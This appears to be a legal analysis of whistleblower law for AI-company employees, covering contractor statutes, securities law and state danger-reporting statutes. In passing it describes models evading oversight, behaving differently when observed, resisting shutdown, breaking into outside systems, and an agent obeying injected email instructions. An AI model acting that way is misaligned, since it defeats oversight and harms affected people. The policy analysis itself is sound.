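She must also show that the danger is substantial and specific. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* explains that lawyers applying this test look at the nature of the harm, how likely it is and when it may occur. To help show this, the safety researcher could describe what the model did in her tests, how often it did it and when the company plans to release it. But she would also have to explain how a model that evades oversight is likely to hurt people, which is harder than explaining the danger of a model that can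 disable a hospital's computers.

### Researchers who never touch the contract

The statutes seem to cover a contractor's whole staff, including employees who do no government work, as is the case for most people at a leading AI company. They protect "an employee of a contractor," and section 4701 defines a contractor as "a person awarded a contract with an agency," which is normally the company. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) also describes the people it protects as employees of contractors, without requiring them to work on a contract. The University of Alabama's notice is narrower, describing protection for "employees working on" a contract, but it is only a summary and does not change the statute.

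Her duties could still matter indirectly. In *Kappouta*, the court found it significant that the incident had nothing to do with the linguist's work under the contract. A researcher who reported a violation of law in a purely commercial project would face the same objection. If she instead reported a danger to the public, she could answer that the statute's protection depends only on who employs her and what she reasonably believes.

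It can be hard to tell whether a researcher's employer is a contractor. The Defense Department announced a $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025, and awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI a month later. The OpenAI award went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and OpenAI could therefore argue that a researcher on the parent company's payroll does not work for the contractor. That award was also an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible arrangement for developing prototypes that is distinct from ordinary contracts and grants under defense law. An employer could argue that such an agreement alone does not make it a contractor under section 4701.

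AI companies also sell to agencies through cloud providers and other intermediaries. A company that adapts its model for an agency under another firm's contract looks like a subcontractor, but one that sells that firm its standard commercial service might say it is only a supplier. An employee may not be able to tell which her company is, because she may never see the agreement.

### When the contract ends

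Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a company's status can change for reasons unrelated to its employees. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

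Neither contractor statute addresses whether employees remain protected after an agency bars their employer or a contract expires. The answer probably depends on when the disclosure and the firing occurred. If a company fired a researcher for a protected disclosure while it held a defense contract, nothing in section 4701 suggests that she would lose her claim when the contract ended. If she made the disclosure during the contract and the company fired her a month after it expired, the company might argue that it was no longer a contractor. She could reply that it was still "a person awarded a contract," and that otherwise any employer could avoid liability by waiting for the contract to expire before retaliating. Her claim would be weakest if she first made the disclosure after the company's last contract had ended.

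However, a Pentagon designation would not necessarily end all of a company's federal work. If the company kept a contract with a civilian agency, or a subcontract under one, section 4712 would still apply. It could then protect a researcher who reported a danger to the public, if courts accept the literal reading. If the company had no federal work left, its models would be no less dangerous, but the researcher would probably have no protection under either statute.

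An employee first complains to the inspector general of the agency involved, and the agency's head decides whether to order relief. This could also be awkward in a defense case, because the Pentagon could have to judge a company with which it was in open conflict. An employee who gets no relief from the agency can take her claim to federal court.

### False statements about a model's testing

The False Claims Act bans retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop fraud involving government money (31 U.S.C. § 3730(h)). It could therefore cover self-employed testers, whom the contractor statutes leave out.

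Suppose an AI company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The contract requires the company to test how often the model misses an emergency and to report the results. The model fails the test, but the company reports that it passed and bills the department. An engineer who knows the real results could reasonably see this as fraud.

Before 2009 the act protected mainly people who were taking steps toward a lawsuit. According to The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026), it would now probably protect the engineer if she objected to her supervisor, took the matter to the compliance department or refused to sign the false report. She would not need to have planned a lawsuit or even heard of the act. A jury instructed to this effect awarded more than $819,000 to Huang, a client of the firm who sued the University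 of Virginia after opposing what he believed were false claims.

The act is much less useful if no public money is at stake. If the company gave the same false results to a government laboratory testing the model for free, or misled only the public, it might be committing another offense, but it would not be making a false claim for payment. If the company has told the government the truth, the safety researcher cannot use the act merely because the company is about to release a dangerous model.

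The engineer in the example could also use a contractor statute, since she has evidence of a violation related to a federal contract. This would help if she wrote to a senator, because the contractor statutes name members of Congress as recipients and the False Claims Act does not. Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act Whistleblower Protection for Defense Contractor Whistleblowers* explains that the contractor statutes also set an easier test of causation, while the False Claims Act lets her go directly to court.

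### The bill to expand contractor protections

Congress came close to strengthening both contractor statutes in 2026. The Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* by unanimous consent on April 29, and a second version on May 21. The House passed its version, H.R. 5578, on July 20, in a vote that the National Whistleblower Center (2026) described as unanimous.

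The House bill and the second Senate version would make several of the same changes:

- They would protect contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their employees, which could help independent model testers.
- They would expressly protect former employees who made their disclosures before they left.
- They would protect a worker who refuses an order to break a law related to a federal contract or grant.
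- They would stop employers from using an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute to keep a worker out of court.

The bills would also close an exception for retaliation that the government orders, by specifying that no executive-branch official has the authority to request a reprisal. Currently, an official's request excuses a reprisal only if it was a mandatory order that the official had the authority to give. No court has decided whether an instruction under Trump's November order could qualify, according to National Law Review.

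Both bills would put the wording on danger in its own clause of section 4712, as section 4701 already does. This would strengthen the argument that the danger need not concern a contract. It would not settle the question, because neither bill is explicit on this point and an employer could cite Burlison's description in the House debate.

The Senate's second version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026), would delete the intelligence exclusions from both statutes, while the House version would keep them. An engineer who discovered a flaw while installing a model at the National Security Agency could therefore gain protection only under the Senate's text.

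The House and Senate must agree on one text before the bill can go to the president, as FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes. The House bill went onto the Senate's calendar on July 21 and seems to have gone no further. The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section was still unchanged on November 11. If the chambers do not agree before the new Congress convenes in January, the bill will expire and have to be reintroduced.

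## Telling securities regulators, and what changes when an AI company goes public

Anthropic's staff gained a new legal protection in November 2026, when the company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud, including to any member of Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act also applies to private companies and offers rewards, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Neither law deals with safety, so an employee who fears a model is dangerous can normally use them only if her company has also deceived someone about it, usually its investors.

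### Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress wrote section 806 after learning that employees of Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had tried to report the fraud and suffered retaliation. An outside lawyer had advised Enron officials that the law generally allowed such retaliation.

The section's text, which the Labor Department publishes as *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, binds companies that have a class of securities registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it. In practice, these are mostly companies whose shares trade on an exchange. The section also binds their contractors, as well as any subsidiary whose finances appear in the parent company's consolidated accounts. It protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be any of the following:

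- mail, wire, bank, securities or commodities fraud;
- a violation of any SEC rule;
- a violation of any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

An employee can report the fraud to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. The agency doesn't have to be the SEC, so an employee who described the fraud to the Federal Trade Commission, for example, could still use section 806.

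Wire fraud covers almost any scheme to get money by lying over the internet, including schemes that target customers. The Labor Department's review board and a federal appeals court have held that an employee who reports wire fraud need not show that the fraud also harmed shareholders. An engineer might qualify for protection if she reported that her company had faked test results to sell a model to hospitals.

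The Supreme Court extended section 806 to employees of a public company's private contractors in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (Ginsburg, 2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which were public companies with no employees of their own. Lawson had questioned accounting methods that she thought overstated the funds' expenses, and Zang had pointed out inaccuracies in a draft SEC filing. Both alleged retaliation. Their employers argued that section 806 protected only a public company's own employees. The Court disagreed, partly because a contractor can rarely fire anyone except its own staff, so the ban on retaliation by contractors would otherwise achieve very little.

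The Court did not decide how far this protection extends. According to Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014), the Court mentioned possible limits, including a requirement that the contractor's work last a significant period.

*Lawson* could help people who test AI models from outside. Suppose a listed developer hires a small private firm to test its models for a year, then misreports the firm's findings to investors. If an employee of the firm told a senator about the misreporting and the firm fired her to keep its client happy, she would have a good claim. Unpaid evaluators would have more trouble, because their organization might not count as a contractor. Anthropic recently gave six external researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to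 better AI regulation?* (2026). Whether section 806 covers such researchers could depend on the terms of the arrangement.

### Dodd-Frank protects people who tell the SEC

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data-center company Digital Realty, alleged that it fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which is in some ways more generous than section 806. The Congressional Research Service notes that Dodd-Frank lets a worker go straight to court and recover double back pay.

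The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Somers in February 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission." The Court held that the act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect people who haven't reported a violation to the SEC.

An employee can therefore be protected by one law but not the other. Suppose an engineer at a listed AI company has evidence that the company lied about safety tests in its annual report. She writes only to a senator, and the company fires her. Section 806 protects her because it covers reports to members of Congress, but Dodd-Frank doesn't because she never contacted the SEC. If she had sent the SEC a written report before she wrote to the senator, she could use both laws, even if the company fired her over the letter to the senator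 and didn't know about the SEC report.

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies to employers in general, which is an advantage for people at private companies. The table assumes that an employee reports securities fraud by her own employer and that the employer is not a public company's contractor.

| Whom she tells | Protection if her employer is listed | Protection if her employer is private |
|---|---|---|
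| Only her supervisor | Section 806 | Neither law |
| Only a senator | Section 806 | Neither law |
| The SEC, in writing | Both laws | Dodd-Frank |

The same part of Dodd-Frank, *Securities whistleblower incentives and protection*, also created the SEC's reward program. If the SEC collected $20 million from an AI company for misleading investors, an engineer whose tip led to the case would get 10% to 30% of it, or $2 million to $6 million. The program pays nothing in cases of $1 million or less. In 2024 two investment firms paid a combined $400,000, too little for an award, to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

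The tipster doesn't have to be an employee, and she can remain anonymous at first if she has a lawyer. But the SEC doesn't pay people whose main duties are compliance or internal audit unless one of several exceptions applies. It might have to decide whether a safety evaluator's main duties count as compliance or internal audit.

### When a safety problem becomes a securities problem

Companies may sell shares in a dangerous business as long as they don't mislead investors about it. Securities fraud normally requires a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, made by a speaker who knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. Silence is usually not enough. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, though they can sue if the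 omission makes something else the company said misleading.

Whether the safety researcher is protected when she reports her test results depends on what her company said about them. Suppose the company is now listed and publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, claiming that the model passed every test of whether it evades oversight. Executives repeat the claim to stock analysts. The researcher ran the tests and knows that the model failed a third of them. If she tells the SEC and a senator, both laws should protect her, because she can reasonably believe that the company lied about something investors care about. A model that evades oversight could bring lawsuits and drive away customers.

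Now suppose the company publishes her results accurately and releases the model anyway. She thinks this is reckless and says so to the same people. Neither law protects her, even if she is right about the danger, because the company has not deceived anyone. This situation may be more common, since leading AI companies often publish unflattering test results.

Promises and opinions are harder to classify. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An employee who thought the company was moving too fast could not easily call this fraud, because people can disagree about how much confidence is necessary. Her case would be stronger with evidence that executives never meant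 to keep the promise, such as an email setting a release date regardless of test results.

A number is easier to check. Anthropic said in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Nothing suggests that the figure is wrong. But if a company published such a figure and an engineer had records showing that the true figure was 1%, she could point to a specific false statement. The company might reply that the difference was too small to matter to investors.

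Employees of listed companies can also report a violation of SEC rules even if the violation isn't fraud. One rule requires these companies to have procedures for getting important information to the people who prepare their SEC filings. If managers hid serious safety incidents from those people, an employee could reasonably believe that this broke the rule.

Poor safety work alone doesn't break these rules, though. Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess the company's controls over financial reporting, and many public companies must also have an independent auditor verify them. The Korea Times article proposes similar rules for critical AI safety controls. If Congress or the SEC adopted them, an employee could report a badly run testing program as a violation without having to show that the company lied.

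### Which AI companies are public

Most of the leading US developers are now listed companies or belong to one.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 12, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Listed |
| OpenAI | Private |

Employees of a subsidiary have much the same protection as those of the parent company, as long as the parent includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. But courts have generally refused to apply section 806 to people employed outside the United States, so it probably doesn't protect the many Google DeepMind researchers in London.

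A former xAI engineer's case shows why the date of a listing matters. Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly warned that its Grok chatbot lacked proper safeguards. He sued under California law in June 2026, shortly before SpaceX went public, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Section 806 would have been little help to him because xAI was still private when it fired him. His warnings were also mostly about discrimination and weapons. He does allege that a co-founder misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required by European Union rules, but that alleged deception was aimed at a regulator, not an investor.

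### What the listing changed at Anthropic

Before the listing, an Anthropic employee who suspected that the company had misled investors had Dodd-Frank's protection only if she told the SEC. Section 806 now also protects her if she tells a senator or her manager. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus.

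Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration papers on June 1 and filed them publicly on October 26. Section 806 doesn't mention companies that have only applied to sell shares, so it probably began to apply to Anthropic when its registration took effect, at about the time of the listing. It would not protect someone the company fired in October. But if an employee complained to her manager in October about a false statement in the prospectus, and the company fired her for it in December, she would have a good argument for protection. The section forbids a listed company to fire someone over a lawful report and doesn't require the report to come after the listing.

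The company also now makes many more statements that an employee could find to be false. It must file quarterly and annual reports, and its executives will take questions from analysts. The SEC had already examined its claims during the confidential review. In such a review, SEC staff may ask a company to support its claims or expand its discussion of risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

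The Korea Times' article argues that public listings could give companies more reason to prevent safety failures. This argument is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies, because its new shareholders have little power over it. A single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who dislike the company's safety record can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them.

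Employees also have more at stake financially. The Tech Portal reports that non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee who reports fraud while still holding most of her shares may reduce their value. She could also face insider-trading charges if she sold shares because of a danger the public didn't know about.

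### What OpenAI's plans would change

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a stock listing. It had not decided on a date and said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company," according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). By December, it expected to go public in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

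Investors in private companies can also be victims of securities fraud. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its technology could do. If an OpenAI employee had evidence that the company had misled investors about a model's safety in its current fundraising, Dodd-Frank would protect her for telling the SEC. If she told only a senator, she would probably have no protection under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley.

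She might try to use *Lawson* by arguing that OpenAI is a contractor of Microsoft, a public company to which it supplies models. But she would probably need to report a fraud connected with that work, such as false test results that Microsoft had passed on to its shareholders. If OpenAI went public, she would no longer need this argument. She would have the same choice of recipients that Anthropic's employees now have, but she would still not be protected for reporting a danger that OpenAI had honestly disclosed.

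### Do risk warnings make fraud harder to show?

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist shutdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that models might detect when the company is testing them, which limits what the tests can show.

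Anthropic's prospectus describes the dangers of advanced AI at length, which makes it much harder to accuse the company in general terms of hiding them. An employee who made that accusation to the SEC would have to explain the disclosures, and if the company fired her, its lawyers could quote them to argue that her belief in a fraud was unreasonable. The safety researcher's main finding, that a model behaves differently under observation, would come close to repeating one of the prospectus's warnings.

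Some critics think the warnings are still too mild. Mowshowitz argues that the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI could kill humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Before the filing appeared, the website The State of AI suggested that if the prospectus understated the risk, a senior employee would be publicly contradicting the company. But this is weak evidence of fraud, because such forecasts are opinions on which informed people disagree, and investors can read Hubinger's for themselves.

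A company gets much less protection from a warning that describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. The federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to sue Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 on this theory. Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when, according to the investors, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling, so the decision stands.

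These rulings could help an AI employee who knows about a concealed incident. Anthropic's filing warned that models could gain access to other organizations' systems, and the company has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models did so during cybersecurity evaluations. An employee could not base a fraud claim on incidents the company made public. But if another developer gave the same warning while hiding a similar break-in, an employee who reported it would have a strong claim to protection, because she could identify a specific event that made the warning misleading.

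### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen used securities law in this way against Facebook. She was a product manager there until May 2021 and copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The complaints compared the company's research with what it had told investors and the public. Some of the research found that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. That harm was not a securities violation, so the complaints argued that Facebook had misled investors about what it knew. Facebook denied this and said that she had misrepresented its research.

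Haugen also gave documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal* and testified before a Senate subcommittee in October 2021. Her complaints to the SEC made her a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank, but that law mainly protects people's jobs, and she had already resigned. She faced a greater risk of being sued over the documents or her confidentiality agreement. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Neither that rule nor the two statutes gave her a right to share documents with a newspaper.

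Facebook did not sue her, and one of its executives told senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to them, so her case never tested how far the law would have protected her. In the years that followed, the SEC announced no case against Facebook based on her complaints. Her research findings reached the public mainly through the newspaper, and her disclosures to it had the least legal protection.

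## Reporting a danger when no law has been broken

Frances Haugen's lawyers described harm to teenagers as a fraud on investors because securities law does not cover the harm itself. Some other whistleblower statutes protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if her employer has broken no law. Federal employees have this protection, and so do employees of federal contractors, although courts have not settled how far the protection for contractors' employees extends. New York and Illinois give it to private employees in general. The general whistleblower law in California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not include it.

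### Why the difference matters for AI

Most whistleblower statutes protect only reports of violations. In a heavily regulated industry this may be enough, because a serious danger usually involves a violation. An airline mechanic who finds a cracked part can probably name the maintenance regulation that forbids flying with it. But few rules govern how a company trains or tests an AI model, so an engineer can have strong evidence of a danger and no regulation to cite.

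The law on a new technology can also stay unclear for years. Bullock and Arnold cite Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. Its legality was unclear at first, and by the time courts ruled, similar services had appeared with slightly different technology. Some of those won in the lower courts before the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005. An employee who wanted to report such a service would have had to guess how judges would rule. Under a danger standard, she can rely on what she knows about the technology, but she has to show that the danger is substantial and specific.

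### The police chief who warned about traffic accidents

The leading case on those words concerns Teresa Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that a lack of money had left her with too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the newspaper published her remarks, and fired her in July 2004.

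The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the firing. It reasoned that she had merely expressed one side of a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the appeals court that reviews many of the board's decisions held that this was the wrong test. A decision about police budgets is a matter of policy, but it can also put people in danger, and an employee may report the danger. The court listed several factors for judging whether a danger qualifies:

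- **Likelihood.** A harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not count.
- **Timing.** A harm expected soon counts for much more than one in the distant future.
- **Severity.** The potential consequences must be serious.

In the court's view, likelihood and timing affect whether a danger is specific, and severity affects whether it is substantial. The court also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who says that the agency is doing too little for the environment is not.

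The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later. Chambers had told the reporter that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the court held that the law protected this statement because she had identified a serious harm that was already happening and explained its cause. The law did not protect her for telling the same reporter that she had asked for $8 million more, which was part of the same complaint but didn't describe a danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her removal, six and a half years after it had fired her.

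The 2010 decision also reviewed earlier cases, in which employees had succeeded when they described harm that had already occurred or detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. One had coughed up blood because of the Air Force's sandblasting methods. Another designed body armor for soldiers and warned that real mines were far more powerful than those the Army had told him to plan for.

All these cases involved federal employees, so they don't bind a judge applying New York or Illinois law. But those states' laws use nearly the same wording, and their judges may well look to the federal cases for guidance.

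### Three warnings about AI

Suppose an engineer tests an AI agent that hospitals use to manage prescriptions. She finds that in 30 of 100 trials it obeys hostile instructions hidden in incoming emails, and that an attacker could use this flaw to change a patient's dose. She has a strong claim to protection because she has measured how likely an attack is to work, hospitals are already using the agent, and a wrong dose can kill. Like the body-armor designer, she doesn't have to wait until someone dies. Her claim would be weaker if the company had not yet released the agent and planned to fix the flaw first.

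The safety researcher whose model evades oversight has a harder case. Her best precedent may be a case about nuclear weapons, in which an employee of the agency that transports them objected to a plan to give responsibility for safety to people without the right training. No accident had occurred, but the Federal Circuit held that the employee's detailed account of the risks was enough for the board to hear her case. The researcher could argue that a model that behaves well only when observed has also weakened a safeguard everyone relies on. Her employer would answer that nuclear weapons are plainly dangerous, while a model that evades monitoring may not be capable of much harm.

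The researcher would therefore need to describe what the model could do when nobody is watching and which systems it can reach. She could also cite the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems as evidence that models have already escaped their limits. With those details she would have a reasonable argument, but she might well lose if she reported only that the model had failed an oversight test.

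The third warning is a general forecast like that of Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Suppose a researcher at another company tells a senator only that she sees a 10% chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. The court did not describe its factors as multiplying the probability of harm by the number of deaths, a calculation that might make this the most important of the three warnings. The statute requires a danger to be specific as well as substantial, so even the most severe possible harm may not make up for vagueness.

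Her estimate doesn't identify a model, a flaw or a date. The board has said that the law does not protect revealing a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril." A 10% chance is not negligible, but a judge would probably find the danger ill-defined. She would do better to report the evidence behind her estimate, such as tests showing that a model her company is about to release can help a novice make a biological weapon.

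### Federal laws on particular hazards

Several federal statutes protect people who report hazards in a particular industry, but only some of them cover hazards that break no law. None covers the dangers of general-purpose AI models as such, but a few could apply when a company puts a model into a car, a toy or a factory.

| Hazard | Main workers protected | Is a danger enough without a violation? | AI system it might reach |
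|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Employees of nuclear operators, their contractors and federal nuclear agencies | Usually not, except in some testimony | Software that helps to run a reactor |
| Consumer products | Employees of manufacturers, private labelers, distributors and retailers | No | A talking toy or household robot |
| Vehicle manufacturing | Employees of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers | Yes, if it is a vehicle defect | A car's driving software |
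| Commercial trucking | Drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and some others | Yes, if the worker refuses to operate an unsafe vehicle | A truck's automated driving system |
| Railroads | Railroad employees | Yes | Software that controls trains |
| Workplace safety | Most private employees | Yes, if it endangers workers | A robot that could injure staff |

Under consumer-product law, hiding a danger can itself be a violation. The law's whistleblower provision, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, protects employees who report a violation to their employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. A separate rule requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about product defects that could create a substantial hazard. If a toy company learned that its talking bear was telling children how to light matches and hid this from the commission, an employee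 could report the concealment as a violation. But the law defines a consumer product as an "article," which probably doesn't include a chatbot on a website.

The vehicle-manufacturing law may be the most useful of these to an AI engineer, because it covers defects as well as violations. An AI company that sold driving software to a carmaker might count as a parts supplier. If one of its engineers found that the software failed to recognize pedestrians at night, she could tell her employer or the Secretary of Transportation. Writing to a senator instead would be risky, because the law doesn't mention members of Congress.

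Under an unusual condition in the trucking law, a driver who refuses to operate a truck because its automated driving system seems dangerous is protected only if the driver first asked the employer to fix the problem and the employer did not fix it.

Workplace safety law covers AI companies. It could protect an engineer who complained that an experimental robot kept hitting people in the laboratory. It probably would not protect her for warning that a model could harm the public after release, because the law concerns employees' own working conditions. She would also have only 30 days after the retaliation to file a complaint, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

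None of these laws covers an engineer who discovers that a general-purpose model can design a biological weapon. Unless her employer has a federal contract or has deceived someone, she will probably have to rely on state law.

### California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects public and private employees who report violations of federal, state or local law to a government agency, or to someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. They do not have to tell their employer first. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold called the section the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, but pointed out that it doesn't cover dangers that involve no violation of law. A newer state law, SB 53, covers some catastrophic risks.

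An employee may be able to find a violation connected to the danger. In Bullock and Arnold's example of a model that could carry out devastating cyberattacks, the company also publicly misrepresents its test results. An employee could reasonably suspect that this broke a law against deceiving consumers, and section 1102.5 would protect her for reporting it.

### New York

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law once protected an employee only if she reported an actual violation that also endangered the public, as *Old Labor Law Section 740* shows. She could lose her claim if she was reasonably mistaken about the law. The current text, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is either a violation or a danger to the public.

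The section protects reports to a supervisor or a "public body," which includes Congress and "any member or employee thereof," so a letter to a senator or a conversation with her staff qualifies. It also protects employees who testify before a public body investigating the danger, and those who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity. It covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it applies even if reporting problems is part of the worker's job. It may be the best general state law in the country for someone whose job is testing models.

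It has one important condition. Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if:

- the danger to the public is imminent and serious;
- she reasonably believes that telling her supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence;
- the activity could endanger a child's welfare;
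- she reasonably believes that someone would be physically harmed as a result of telling the supervisor;
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The safety researcher's managers would probably have seen her test results already, but if she worked in New York, she would still need some reason to think they would not act, such as an email approving the release without changes. Without such evidence, her safest course would be to send her supervisor a written warning, wait a reasonable time and then write to the senator.

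The danger must also come from an "activity, policy or practice of the employer." The section would cover her warning about her own company's plan to release the model, but probably not a warning about a competitor's model or the AI industry in general.

### Illinois

Illinois also used to protect only reports of violations. Since January 1, 2025, its *Whistleblower Act* has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees or to public health or safety. An employee can report such a danger to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member, and doesn't have to tell the company first. She needs only a "good faith belief" in the danger, which seems to require sincerity but not necessarily good grounds.

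The same amendment made the act less clear about disclosures to legislators. The previous version, preserved in the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, protected testimony before "a legislative commission or committee," but the amendment removed those words. The act now refers to public bodies, which it defines mainly as state and local ones, and doesn't mention Congress. An employee who wrote to a US senator would have to argue that the senator's office was a "government agency," and a court might disagree. She would be safer if she also reported the danger to a regulator.

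The act also protects fewer refusals than New York's law, because it covers an employee who refuses to take part in something only if she believes that doing so would violate the law. An Illinois engineer could report a dangerous release to a state agency, but she might lose her job for refusing to work on it.

| | California section 1102.5 | New York section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|---|
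| Covers a danger that breaks no law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief required | Reasonable | Reasonable | Good faith |
| Covers a letter to a US senator | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Must tell the employer first | No | Yes, with exceptions, before going to a public body | No |

### The court-made claim

In most states, an employee whom these statutes don't protect can still try to sue under the public-policy exception to at-will employment. Judges created this exception, so it has no fixed list of what she can report or to whom. States differ on whether she must report first to her employer or to the government.

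A California case helps explain why lawyers disagree about whether AI workers are protected when they report a danger but no law has been broken. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an aircraft parts inspector lost his job after complaining inside the company that it was shipping defective parts. The state's supreme court let him sue without proving that his employer had broken the law. That ruling gives some support to Stephen Kohn, who told TechTarget that a valid concern about a catastrophe should be enough. But the court based the public policy behind the inspector's claim on federal aircraft safety regulations, and AI engineers often have no comparable regulations to cite.

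A judge might find a public policy in a new AI safety law, even if the company had not clearly violated it. Until courts decide such cases, an engineer who has another option would be unwise to rely on this claim. New York's courts don't recognize it, but section 740 now gives workers there much of the same protection.

### Should the law protect warnings about danger?

Supporters of the danger standard argue that employees will often recognize a new hazard before legislators write a rule about it. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend New York's approach. They would not limit protection to a list of ways AI might cause a catastrophe, because the list could omit an important one.

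A 2025 draft report on frontier AI by California's advisers seemed to suggest a different solution, which was to protect people who reported risky conduct that violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. Under such a rule, employees of a company that made few commitments would have few violations to report.

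The main objection to a danger standard is that it could protect speculation and ordinary disagreements. An employee who thinks her company releases models too quickly, or spends too little on safety, can easily describe her opinion as a warning of danger. Managers have to make these decisions, and an employee who loses the argument should not become harder to fire by writing to a senator. A very broad law could also help a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to competitors, although most danger statutes reduce this risk by limiting who can receive protected reports.

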